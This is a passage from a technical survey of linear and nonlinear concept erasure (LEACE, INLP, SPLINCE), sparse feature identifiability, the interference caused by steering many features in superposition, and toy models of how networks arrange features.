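Belrose and colleagues aim for linear guardedness. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them with a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. They show that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Replacing each activation with its class mean never raises a linear classifier's expected loss, because the loss is convex. If the class means are all equal, the classifier then makes the same prediction for every input, so it can't beat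 the best constant. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to the best constant prediction lowers the loss.

The class means are equal exactly when the activation $h$ has zero covariance with the label. Let the label be a vector $a$ with one entry per class, equal to 1 for the class that applies and 0 elsewhere. The covariance between $h$ and entry $j$ is the probability of class $j$ times the difference between that class's mean and the overall mean $\mu$. If $\Sigma_{ha}$ is the matrix of these covariances, equal means are therefore equivalent to $\Sigma_{ha}=0$. An edit $h'=Ph+b$ changes this matrix to $P\Sigma_{ha}$, so it guards the concept exactly when $P$ maps every column of $\Sigma_{ha}$ to zero. A concept with $c$ classes gives $c$ columns, but they add up to zero because the entries of $a$ always add up to 1. Guarding the concept therefore requires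 removing at most $c-1$ dimensions.

This condition fixes what $P$ must send to zero and leaves open where everything else goes. LEACE uses that freedom to minimise the average squared distance between $h'$ and $h$. It first whitens the activations, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ (where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$) so that they vary equally in every direction. It then projects orthogonally and undoes the whitening:

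$$h'=h-\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi_a\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu),$$

where $\Pi_a$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_{ha}$. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. The same map is optimal for every way of measuring distance that comes from an inner product. In the original coordinates it is usually oblique, which contradicts the earlier assumption that the gentlest eraser must be an orthogonal projection.

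The formula has a simple meaning when the concept is the value of a single feature $x_i$ and all features vary independently with equal variance. In that case it reduces to

$$h'=h-\big(v_i\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's best linear readout vector. LEACE is then a coefficient edit that relies on a linear estimate. Interference contaminates the estimate, so LEACE also subtracts something on inputs where the feature is absent.

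With correlated features, LEACE removes a blend. In the sum-of-directions model, the covariance with a numerical label is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Cov}(x_j,a)\,w_j,$$

which includes every feature that correlates with the label. If most nurses in the data are women, the direction that LEACE removes for gender contains some of the direction for "nurse". Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, turn this side effect into a score. They erase one concept with LEACE and record the share of a second concept's recoverability that disappears, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete loss. The score can differ depending on which of the two concepts goes first.

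### Why rounds of INLP do not measure a concept's size

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which projects out one classifier's direction after another, removes far more dimensions than LEACE. Belrose and colleagues compared the two on parts of speech, a concept with 18 classes, in the 768-dimensional activations of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360. After INLP, a new linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than always guessing the most common class. By the $q/d$ rule, an unrelated feature with a random direction would lose about 2% of its squared length to LEACE and about 47% to INLP.

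The larger number might suggest that the network spreads parts of speech over hundreds of dimensions. Researchers have drawn conclusions of this sort, most recently about physical variables in video models. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that the inference is invalid. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent standard normal variables, let the concept be the sign of $S$, and let the activation be

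$$h=(S+aN,\;N)$$

for some number $a$. Changing $a$ only mixes the coordinates in a reversible way, so no information comes or goes, and for every $a$ an edit that removes one dimension makes the activation independent of the concept. INLP nevertheless stops after one round if $a=0$ and after two if $a$ is anything else.

This happens because a feature's direction differs from its readout vector. In this example $S$ has the direction $(1,0)$, but the vector that reads it without interference from $N$ is $(1,-a)$. INLP removes the readout vector. With $a=1$, what remains after the first round is proportional to $S+2N$, from which a linear predictor can still explain about 13% of the variance in the label. LEACE removes the direction $(1,0)$ instead, so it finishes in a single step.

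The discrepancy can be much larger in higher dimensions. Jin and colleagues placed a two-dimensional concept in an eight-dimensional space and removed one direction per round. The procedure took two rounds with perpendicular coordinates. It took eight under each of 200 reversible mixings that stretched the space unevenly, which removed every direction in the space. Measuring angles with the data's covariance brought the count back to two every time. A high number of INLP rounds may therefore reflect the activation's coordinates as much as the concept, and an experiment that uses hundreds of projections to erase a concept also erases a large part of everything else.

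### Several concepts and their intersections

LEACE needs only a longer label vector to erase several concepts at once. Erasing concepts with $c_1,\dots,c_m$ classes removes at most $(c_1-1)+\dots+(c_m-1)$ dimensions, so erasing a hundred yes-or-no concepts removes at most a hundred. Erasing them one after another also works. If activations have zero covariance with a label, any linear map of them does too, so the second eraser cannot undo the first.

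Guarding two attributes separately doesn't guard their combinations. Suppose attributes $a$ and $b$ each take two values, all four combinations are equally common, and one coordinate of the activation is $+1$ when the attributes agree and $-1$ when they differ. The coordinate's mean is zero for either value of $a$ and for either value of $b$, so it already guards both. But it averages $+1$ for people who have both attributes and $-\tfrac13$ for everyone else, and a linear classifier can use that gap to pick out the first group.

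To hide the intersections of two yes-or-no attributes as well, an eraser has to equalise the means of all four groups, which can require removing up to three dimensions instead of two. For $m$ such attributes, the number of dimensions removed rises from $m$ to as many as $2^m-1$. The maximum is 1,023 for ten attributes, 2,047 for eleven and 4,095 for twelve, and the last of these is more than the number of dimensions in Gemma 2 2B's activation.

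The eraser must remove the full number of dimensions only if the groups' means differ in that many independent directions. If each attribute shifts the mean by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the means of all $2^m$ groups lie in an $m$-dimensional space, and guarding the intersections removes no more dimensions than guarding the attributes. The extra dimensions come from features that respond to particular combinations of attributes. Estimating them also takes more data, because the number of groups doubles with each added attribute, leaving fewer examples in each.

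An erased concept can also be recovered from the output of a later classifier. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, with red clusters in two opposite quadrants and blue clusters in the other two. A linear classifier cannot tell red from blue, but a softmax classifier with four output classes can learn to predict the quadrant, which determines the colour. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this leakage cannot happen when the later classifier has only two classes, under the simplifying assumption that classifiers output only two probability levels. That guarantee does not cover the final layer of a language model, which chooses among thousands of tokens.

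### Keeping a task while erasing a concept

LEACE changes the activations as little as possible overall, without regard to which information matters. SPLINCE, the method that *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces, adds a second demand. Given a task label $y$, such as a person's profession, the matrix must satisfy both

$$P\,\Sigma_{ha}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy}=\Sigma_{hy}.$$

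These conditions are the same as the exact-count conditions, with covariance columns replacing feature directions. A solution exists when the concept columns and the task columns span subspaces that intersect only at zero. If both labels are binary, each contributes one vector, and the requirements conflict only when the two vectors are parallel.

Among all matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the activations least. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for the whitened directions that are perpendicular to the concept's. Let the columns of $V$ be one for the space that contains the task's whitened directions and everything perpendicular to both the concept's and the task's. The solution is

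$$P=\Sigma^{1/2}\,V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\,U^\top\,\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

As the two labels' directions approach each other, $U^\top V$ approaches a singular matrix, and the edit stretches activations by the same factor of $1/\sin\theta$ as before, now measured in whitened coordinates. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* lists such distortion as a limitation, along with occasional failures in middle layers.

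Whether the extra constraint helps depends on how the edited activations are used. LEACE and SPLINCE are projections that send the same subspace to zero, so a reversible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. A linear classifier retrained on the edited activations without regularisation therefore makes identical predictions in both cases. The choice matters for a frozen model, because its weights were fitted to the features' original positions.

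In one test, LEACE and SPLINCE were applied to a frozen Llama 2 7B to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Both nearly removed the stereotype effect. Before editing, one unit of factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. LEACE reduced this factor to 12.1, and SPLINCE raised it to 24.3. SPLINCE kept the covariance exactly, as designed, but the model's behaviour still changed because preserving it protects only a single direction, not the values of every feature the model uses.

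Even when SPLINCE has a solution, erasing one feature can conflict with preserving another that is correlated with it. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a data set are nurses, and a linear score gives 1 to nurses and 0 to everyone else. The score averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it helps predict gender. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so an eraser that keeps the gap of 1 between nurses and others within each gender must raise every man's score by 0.6 relative to the women's. Male nurses then score 0.6 higher than female nurses, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the score.

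He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in general for two binary labels in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If a concept and a task are statistically associated, and editing the activations stops linear classifiers from recovering the concept overall but leaves the task's classes with different means, then a linear classifier can still recover some information about the concept within at least one of those classes. This holds for any eraser, including SPLINCE.

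In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's score on the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771.

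He and colleagues then changed the target with a variant, TC-LEACE, that guards the concept separately within each class of the task and allows whatever the task label itself reveals about it. TC-LEACE removes up to two directions instead of one. The diagnosis score recovered to 0.865, and the attacker scored 0.767. In a test on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, mainly the strongly associated pairs benefited.

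Strong association between properties can make it impossible to erase one and keep the others, even under a much weaker standard of erasure. *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues, 2021) studies points with $m$ yes-or-no properties, each of which a flat boundary can separate perfectly. The goal is a projection along one direction after which no flat boundary perfectly separates the first property, but each of the others can still be separated perfectly. If the points are in general position and all $2^m$ combinations of properties occur, such a projection always exists. If even one combination is missing, some data sets have no such projection. Erasure counts as successful here if every flat boundary misclassifies at least one point, so the positive result guarantees far less than guardedness.

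### What linear guardedness leaves behind

LEACE's guarantee holds on the data used to fit it. On new data, errors in the estimated means leave some linear signal, and He and colleagues show that its squared size grows in proportion to $d/n$ for $n$ fitting examples. Nonlinear classifiers can recover more of the erased feature. In the face photographs, after LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new images, depending on the vision model, while a small neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903.

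The sum-of-directions model alone does not predict this. If features vary independently and an eraser sends $w_i$ to zero, the activation no longer depends on $x_i$, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover it. The high scores mean that the attributes in these vision models do not behave like single independent features. Either other features depend on them in ways that covariance does not capture, or the models encode them along curves.

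Two classes can have the same mean but different spreads. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) combine LEACE with a projection that removes the leading differences in spread; together these remove at most three dimensions. They then train a nonlinear classifier to find what is left and reduce it by moving each activation a short distance, only in directions in which nearby natural activations vary. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tracks how much useful information is lost during nonlinear erasure and finds that more capable models, which separate their concepts better, lose less. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees that the erasure is complete.

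Information theory limits every eraser, linear or not. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, define perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited activation $h'$ and the concept $a$, which rules out prediction by any means. If the eraser sees only $h$, then

$$I(h';h)=I(h';a)+I(h';h\mid a)=I(h';h\mid a)\le H(h\mid a).$$

After a concept is erased, the information that survives is at most the entropy of the activation given the concept. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume a finite set of possible activations, with none shared between classes. Each activation therefore determines the concept, so erasure must lose at least the concept's entropy, which is one bit for an evenly split yes-or-no concept.

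An example with four equally likely activations reaches the limit. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are in one class and $h_3$ and $h_4$ are in the other. An eraser that merges $h_1$ with $h_3$ and $h_2$ with $h_4$ removes the class and keeps the remaining bit of information. This works whenever the classes have the same list of probabilities, in any order. A linear eraser might need to remove $2^m-1$ dimensions to erase the intersections of $m$ yes-or-no attributes, but the joint entropy of those attributes is at most $m$ bits. In simulations with known limits, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked much of the concept, while existing nonlinear erasers removed the concept along with much other information.

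A bit that survives in this sense may still be useless to the rest of the network, because any one-to-one relabelling of the edited activations carries the same information, even if no later layer could read it. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the theory to continuous activations, where the best eraser sends each class through its own reversible map onto one shared distribution. Infinitely many choices are equally good by this measure, so Saillenfest narrows them down by assuming that changing the concept moves an activation roughly in a straight line from one class's mean towards the other's. The eraser also has to know each activation's class to apply the right map. In real data the classes overlap, so it sends some activations through the wrong map, and the edited distributions never match exactly.

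## Limits when only a few features are active

A coefficient edit changes only the features it detects on the current input, so its list of features to erase can be far longer than a fixed linear eraser's. Suppose an engineer wants to erase 10,000 features from Gemma 2 2B, and 20 of the dictionary's 65,536 features are active on a typical input. If all features are equally common, about three of the 20 are on the list, so the coefficient edit subtracts only those three contributions. A linear eraser with the same list would delete the entire activation. The coefficient edit's list can contain the whole dictionary, as long as the edit correctly identifies the active features.

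That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the dictionary is random, the 20 active features all have value 1, and the editor reads each feature with its own direction. Interference then gives absent features readouts of typical size $\sqrt{20/2304}\approx0.09$. An editor that subtracted all 10,000 estimates would remove about 4.3 times the activation, because the 10,000 directions overlap in a space of 2,304 dimensions and $10{,}000/2{,}304\approx4.3$.

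Ignoring estimates below ½ solves this problem. Interference passes that threshold only if it exceeds five times its typical size, and among 10,000 features this happens on fewer than one input in a thousand. Once the editor has identified the 20 active features, it can solve for their values together and remove the remaining error. But the threshold also excludes features present at strengths well below ½, so the editor leaves them in place.

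### When an activation determines its features

If two different sets of active features can produce the same activation, no editor can tell which set to edit. A classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, rules this out when

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the dictionary's coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions.

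The proof is short. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ each have at most $k$ nonzero values and give the same activation. Their difference $z$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $Wz=0$. Let $z_i$ be its largest entry in absolute value. Taking the inner product of $Wz$ with $w_i$ gives

$$z_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

The right side has at most $2k-1$ nonzero terms, each at most $\mu|z_i|$. If $z$ were nonzero, $(2k-1)\mu$ would have to be at least 1. The condition on $k$ makes it less than 1, so $z$ is zero.

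In the triangle, $\mu=\tfrac12$ and the theorem's limit is one active feature. The limit can't be two if values may be negative, because red and green at 1 give the same activation as blue at −1. If all values are nonnegative, two active colours are still distinguishable, so the limit can be lower than necessary because the theorem doesn't account for signs.

For the Gemma shape, the Welch bound keeps $\mu$ above 0.0205, so the theorem can cover at most 24 active features. A random dictionary of this shape has a coherence of about 0.13, which lowers the limit to 4. Miller and colleagues, whose SAE allows 20 active latents, note that coherence determines how sparse a representation must be to be identifiable. For the theorem to cover 20 active latents, the coherence would have to be below 1/39, or 0.0256, which is only slightly above the minimum for any dictionary of this shape.

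These numbers are low because the theorem assumes that every pair of directions overlaps as much as the worst pair. Shi and colleagues point out that arguments from coherence stop working at around $\sqrt d$ active features, while stronger properties of the dictionary can guarantee recovery well beyond that. The best known is the restricted isometry property, which holds when any weighted sum of a small group of directions has nearly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. Random dictionaries very probably have this property once $d$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(F/k)$.

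A decoder called basis pursuit then recovers the features. Among all sets of feature values that reproduce the activation, it selects the one with the smallest total absolute value. For a random dictionary of the Gemma shape, Donoho and Tanner's formula for this decoder gives a limit of about 320 active features on a typical input without noise. Greedy decoders instead find the feature with the largest readout, subtract its estimated contribution and read the remainder again, so strong features stop interfering with weak ones. Vompa (2026) found in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that greedy subtraction suits language models, whose activations contain a few strong features and many much weaker ones.

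All these guarantees assume that the editor knows the dictionary and that the dictionary is well behaved. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes the second assumption in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis, along with a maximum number of active features per input.

### The cost of linear readouts

The next layer of a network begins by taking inner products, and it cannot run basis pursuit in a single step. Garg and colleagues therefore separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the sum-of-directions model, $h=Wx$. Linear accessibility means that there are also fixed readout vectors $v_i$ for which

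$$|v_i\cdot h-x_i|<\varepsilon$$

for every feature and every input with at most $k$ active features, whose values may lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

With linear representation alone, a sparse decoder needs a width of about $k\log(F/k)$. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility is more expensive. A width proportional to $k^2\log F$ is enough, and a width of at least a constant times

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac Fk$$

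is necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the width if $k$ stays fixed. But doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width that a sparse decoder needs, and roughly quadruples the width that linear readouts need.

The sufficient width comes from a construction that reads each feature with its own direction and keeps all overlaps between directions below $\varepsilon/k$. Then $k$ active features together contribute less than $\varepsilon$ of interference to any readout. Random directions have overlaps this small once $d$ is about $4k^2\ln F/\varepsilon^2$.

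It is harder to prove that no other choice of readouts does much better. The proof again uses the low rank of the interference matrix $M=V^\top W$, whose diagonal entries are now only close to 1. It has three steps.

1. A theorem by Noga Alon states that an $n$-by-$n$ matrix with ones on its diagonal and all other entries below $t$ in size must have rank at least a constant times $\log n/(t^2\log(1/t))$. Garg and colleagues set $t$ to about $\varepsilon/k$ and apply the theorem to every group of $F/(4k+1)$ features. If $d$ is too small, every such group contains a pair in which one feature's readout picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ from the other.
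2. Draw a graph that joins each interfering pair. No group of that size is free of edges, and Turán's theorem says that such a graph must have many edges. On average there are enough for some readout to pick up more than $\varepsilon/k$ from at least $2k$ other features.
3. At least $k$ of those $2k$ contributions have the same sign. An input that switches on exactly those $k$ features produces more than $\varepsilon$ of interference, which contradicts the accuracy requirement.

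Applying Alon's theorem once, to the whole matrix, would find only one bad pair and lose the dependence on $k$. Shi and colleagues add that the lower bound covers only cases where $k$ grows no faster than $\log F$ and $\varepsilon$ is below ½.

The constants matter as well as the growth rates. For 20 active features and an error of ½, the random construction needs about 71,000 dimensions for 65,536 features, which is more than if every feature had its own dimension. By designing the directions instead, coding theorists can fit 8.4 million of them in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 1/64. Reading each feature along its own direction then gives an error of at most ½ with up to 32 features active. There is no particular reason to expect training to find such an arrangement.

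Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't change how fast the required width grows. Garg and colleagues show that detecting which features are on, when each is either 0 or 1, requires the same width up to constants. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readouts, so if its output separates the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, a threshold on the original readout does too. A standard SAE encoder is a readout with a bias and a ReLU. Vompa infers that language models may store features too densely for such encoders to read. If so, an editor who relies on the SAE would miss those features.

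### Typical inputs

The factor of $k^2$ is the price of covering the worst combination of active features. On most inputs the contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the interference from $k$ features grows like $\sqrt k$. Vompa turns this into a guarantee for a random dictionary and any fixed set of $k$ active features. Without noise, every feature's own direction reads it to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

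$$d\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2F}{\delta}.$$

The width now grows linearly in $k$. At the Gemma shape, with an error of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, the formula allows 17 active features. Noise in the activation takes up part of the allowed error, which lowers that number.

Vompa checked the theory with 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, at widths up to 512 and with up to 24 active features. A Gaussian approximation closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare. The active features were selected at random, independently of the geometry. However, features that often occur together in real text, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so their interference adds up more often than the formula assumes.

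### Why overlapping directions can still be safe to edit

The matrix in Garg and colleagues' proof compares readout vectors with feature directions. It implies that a feature's direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readout vectors, though the feature directions themselves can be almost parallel.

A simplified version of their construction shows how. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1,\dots,c_F$, and add two new axes $a$ and $b$, perpendicular to each other and to everything else. Then set

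$$w_i=c_i+3a,\qquad v_i=c_i+3b.$$

Any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout vectors. Each readout vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction of the feature it reads. Every readout is still exactly as accurate as before, because $v_i\cdot w_j=c_i\cdot c_j$. The large component shared by the feature directions lies along $a$, which is orthogonal to every readout vector.

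Changing the coefficient of feature 1 by one unit shifts the readout of feature $j$ by $v_j\cdot w_1$, which is tiny here, even though projecting out one feature direction removes about 81% of the squared length of all the others. Overlap between feature directions therefore predicts how much length a projection removes, but it can greatly overstate the damage to the network's readouts.

Garg and colleagues also show that this cannot happen when all directions and readout vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readouts are accurate. Each readout vector must then nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. The example doesn't meet this condition because both kinds of vector have length 3.2. On this account, a feature has both an encoder vector and a decoder vector, though researchers have disagreed about which of an SAE latent's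 two vectors is the "true" feature. An engineer predicting side effects should therefore compare one latent's decoder vector with the encoder vectors of the others.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) extends the theory to networks that may not use the best possible readouts. If each readout vector differs from an ideal one by a vector of length at most $\eta$, the additional error is at most $\eta$ times the length of the activation.

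### Steering many features at once

Steering adds features to an input, so sparsity protects it less than it protects removal. Suppose an editor adds $r$ feature directions at once, each with strength $s$, and the network reads each feature with its own direction. The readout of an unrelated feature $j$ shifts by

$$s\sum_{i=1}^{r}w_j\cdot w_i.$$

In a random dictionary, each overlap has variance $1/d$, so the typical shift grows with $\sqrt r$, as it does for coefficient edits with random signs:

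$$s\sqrt{\frac rd}.$$

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, derive the exact distribution for a Gaussian dictionary. Once the sum of the added directions is fixed, the readouts of all the unrelated features are independent normal variables with the same spread. The largest of $F$ such variables is about $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ times the spread, so the most affected feature shifts by about

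$$s\sqrt{\frac{2r\ln F}{d}}.$$

The table gives the results for the Gemma shape with $s=1$. The last column counts the unrelated features whose readouts rise by more than ½, so a detector with that threshold would report them as present.

| Features steered, $r$ | Typical shift | Largest shift | Unrelated features pushed above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0 |
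| 50 | 0.15 | 0.69 | about 23 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.98 | about 540 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 2.19 | about 9,200 |

With 100 steered features, the worst-affected unsteered feature appears almost as strongly as the steered ones. The formula slightly overestimates this strength, and a simulation would typically give about 0.9. False detections increase very quickly between 25 and 100 steered features, even though the typical shift only doubles.

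Steered features count toward the same limit as the input's own features. An activation with 20 active features and 100 steered ones has 120 active features, far more than the 17 that linear readouts can handle reliably. But 120 is well under the limit of about 320 for basis pursuit, so the activation still contains enough information to work out which features are on. Whether the edit fails depends on how the network reads the activation. Correctly removing active features reduces interference, which improves the remaining readouts.

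Learned dictionaries are less favourable than random ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering an SAE feature with many close neighbours also activates those neighbours, and that such a feature reaches the threshold for refusal at a smaller steering strength than an isolated one. If four steered features each overlap an unsteered feature by 0.15 with the same sign, together they shift it by 0.6. With random directions at the Gemma shape, it would take hundreds of steered features to make the typical shift that large.

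### A proposed threshold for collapse

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, proposes that combining features fails abruptly at a critical density $k/d$. Zhou compares two cones. One contains all nonnegative combinations of the active feature directions, and the other, the "safe region", contains all vectors that have no positive inner product with any inactive feature's direction. Zhou calls a combination feasible if the two cones share a nonzero vector. Zhou measures a cone's size by its statistical dimension, the average squared length of a standard normal vector after projection onto the cone, which equals the ordinary dimension when the cone is a subspace. Zhou claims this failure occurs when the two sizes add up to $d$.

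One part of the theory is sound and useful. Interference that is symmetric around zero averages out in a linear system, but a ReLU sets the negative half to zero. If the interference is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average after the ReLU is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about $0.4\sigma$. A layer that sums many such outputs therefore receives a systematic positive shift, even though the original interference averaged zero. Zhou calls this a ratchet, and acknowledges that the ReLU doesn't change how often interference exceeds a positive threshold.

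The steps from there to a critical density are much weaker:

- Zhou labels as heuristic the step in which the accumulated push enlarges the cone of inactive features.
- The explicit formula depends on rough approximations to the size of that cone. It also replaces the size of the active cone with its upper limit, $k$, although a random cone of this kind has a size of about $k/2$.
- The definition of feasibility requires the active cone and the safe region to meet, but the derivation treats their meeting as the collapse.
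- The derivation treats the cone of inactive features and the safe region as interchangeable. Their sizes add up to $d$, so exchanging one for the other changes the condition.

The definition is also too strict for an overcomplete dictionary. With eight random features per dimension, practically every vector has a positive inner product with some inactive feature, so the safe region contains only zero and even a single active feature counts as infeasible. The explicit formula also has no solution at that ratio in any of the forms Zhou gives.

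Zhou's experiment used the vision-language model Qwen-VL-Chat and an SAE with 32,768 latents on activations of width 4,096, or eight latents per dimension. The images came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple objects with known shapes, colours, materials and sizes. Zhou passed 10,000 images through the model and found about 500 latents that corresponded to attributes such as "red" or "cylinder". Zhou then drew $k$ of these latents at random, added their directions with weights between 0.8 and 1.2, and passed the sum through the SAE encoder. Zhou measured the response of all the other latents relative to the length of the added vector, and defined collapse as a ratio above 0.1.

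The unwanted response stayed below 0.001 at low densities and then rose abruptly, at a slightly lower density than the theoretical curve predicted. Zhou computed that curve from the explicit formula, which has no solution at this ratio, so the agreement does not support the proposed threshold. Explaining the abrupt rise requires no special theory, since the steering calculation also predicts such a rise whenever a detector has a threshold. The experiment on CLEVR features could not exceed a density of 0.12 because it had only 500 latents to draw from. It also measured the SAE's response and did not test whether the model's answers got worse.

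The measured overlap between latents is more informative. Latents overlapped by about 0.15 when their attributes were of the same kind, such as two colours, or often occurred together, such as "shiny" and "metal", while random directions at this width would typically overlap by 0.016. This supports Zhou's conclusion that using random dictionaries overestimates how many related features an editor can add.

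### Whether later layers remove interference

Interference in one activation does harm only if later layers respond to it. When features are either 0 or 1, a layer can remove small errors before they build up by rounding every readout below ½ to 0 and every readout above ½ to 1. Steering 10 features at the Gemma shape shifts the worst bystander by 0.31, which rounding would erase. Steering 100 pushes about 540 bystanders past ½, and the same rounding would turn them fully on, which can amplify the damage.

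A layer usually has far fewer neurons than features, so it can't use a separate neuron to round each feature. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which features share neurons, and layers that compute alternate with layers that correct errors. A network built this way can imitate a circuit of width $n$, with at most $k$ values active at a time, using a width that grows like $n^{2/3}k^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof is only a sketch, and it allows failure on a negligible fraction of inputs.

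Li and colleagues calculate how much interference a single layer of threshold units can tolerate when it computes something new. In their main example, the layer must determine, for every pair of features, whether both are present. The necessary width is again proportional to $k\log F$ when $k$ is small compared with $F$. Applied to the Gemma shape, their formulas for large networks give a limit of between 10 and 16 active features. The limit depends on how well the units' thresholds suit the task and on whether the average number of errors must approach zero or all outputs need only be correct with high probability.

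In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested six language models for this kind of error correction. If a network suppresses interference but preserves features, it should respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two. They rotated activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern called an activation plateau. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect passed a set level.

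They summarised the results with an exponent $p$, modelling the response as a function of

$$\sum_i a_i\,|f_i\cdot u|^p,$$

where $u$ is the push, the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions and the weights $a_i$ allow for different sensitivities. At $p=2$ this is a quadratic form with at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, so it can't single out more than $d$ feature directions for special treatment. Any $p$ above 2 makes mixtures less effective than pure directions.

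Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found candidate feature directions by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The exponent for these directions was about 2.3 across the six models. It was smaller but still above 2 for SAE directions, which they tested on Gemma-2-9B, and for directions chosen for their large downstream effect. It was about 2 for random directions and the directions of greatest variance. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was above 2 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones.

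The effect is real but small. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as either direction alone. At $p=2.3$ that is about 5% larger, compared with 41% if each feature had an independent threshold. The true effect could be larger, because imperfect candidate directions would make the measured exponent too low, as they did in the artificial network.

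For someone editing features, the plateaus matter at least as much as the exponent, because they suggest that a small disturbance in an early layer often fades before the output. But the experiment pushed activations along only one or two directions at a time, so it did not reproduce the interference from dozens of simultaneous edits. That interference spreads over thousands of features and could push some of them past their thresholds.

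## Controlled experiments on overlap and isolated edits

The calculations so far were mostly for dictionaries whose directions are random or evenly spread. Training may arrange features differently, and researchers can check this in small artificial networks. Because they generate the inputs themselves, they know the true value of every feature and the correct result of any edit.

### How small networks arrange their features

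Elhage and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. Each input was a list of $F$ features. A feature was zero with a probability that they called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into $d$ numbers, $h=Wx$, and then tried to restore it:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Training minimised the squared errors $(x_i-\hat x_i)^2$, each weighted by an importance that the researchers assigned to the feature.

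Without the ReLU, the best such network gives the $d$ most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. The ReLU network did the same as long as most features were active on most inputs. When Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, it began storing extra features in overlapping directions, and the less important features were the first to overlap.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The network can keep either feature alone or store both in opposite directions, $w_2=-w_1$, as an antipodal pair. If only feature 1 is active, the readout for feature 2 is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the pair causes no error. Errors occur when both features are active and partly cancel. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each option and found that the best one changes abruptly as sparsity or relative importance varies.

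The networks arranged 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions as small groups: antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (eight points arranged like a twisted cube). The groups often lay in perpendicular subspaces, so that a feature interfered only with the others in its group.

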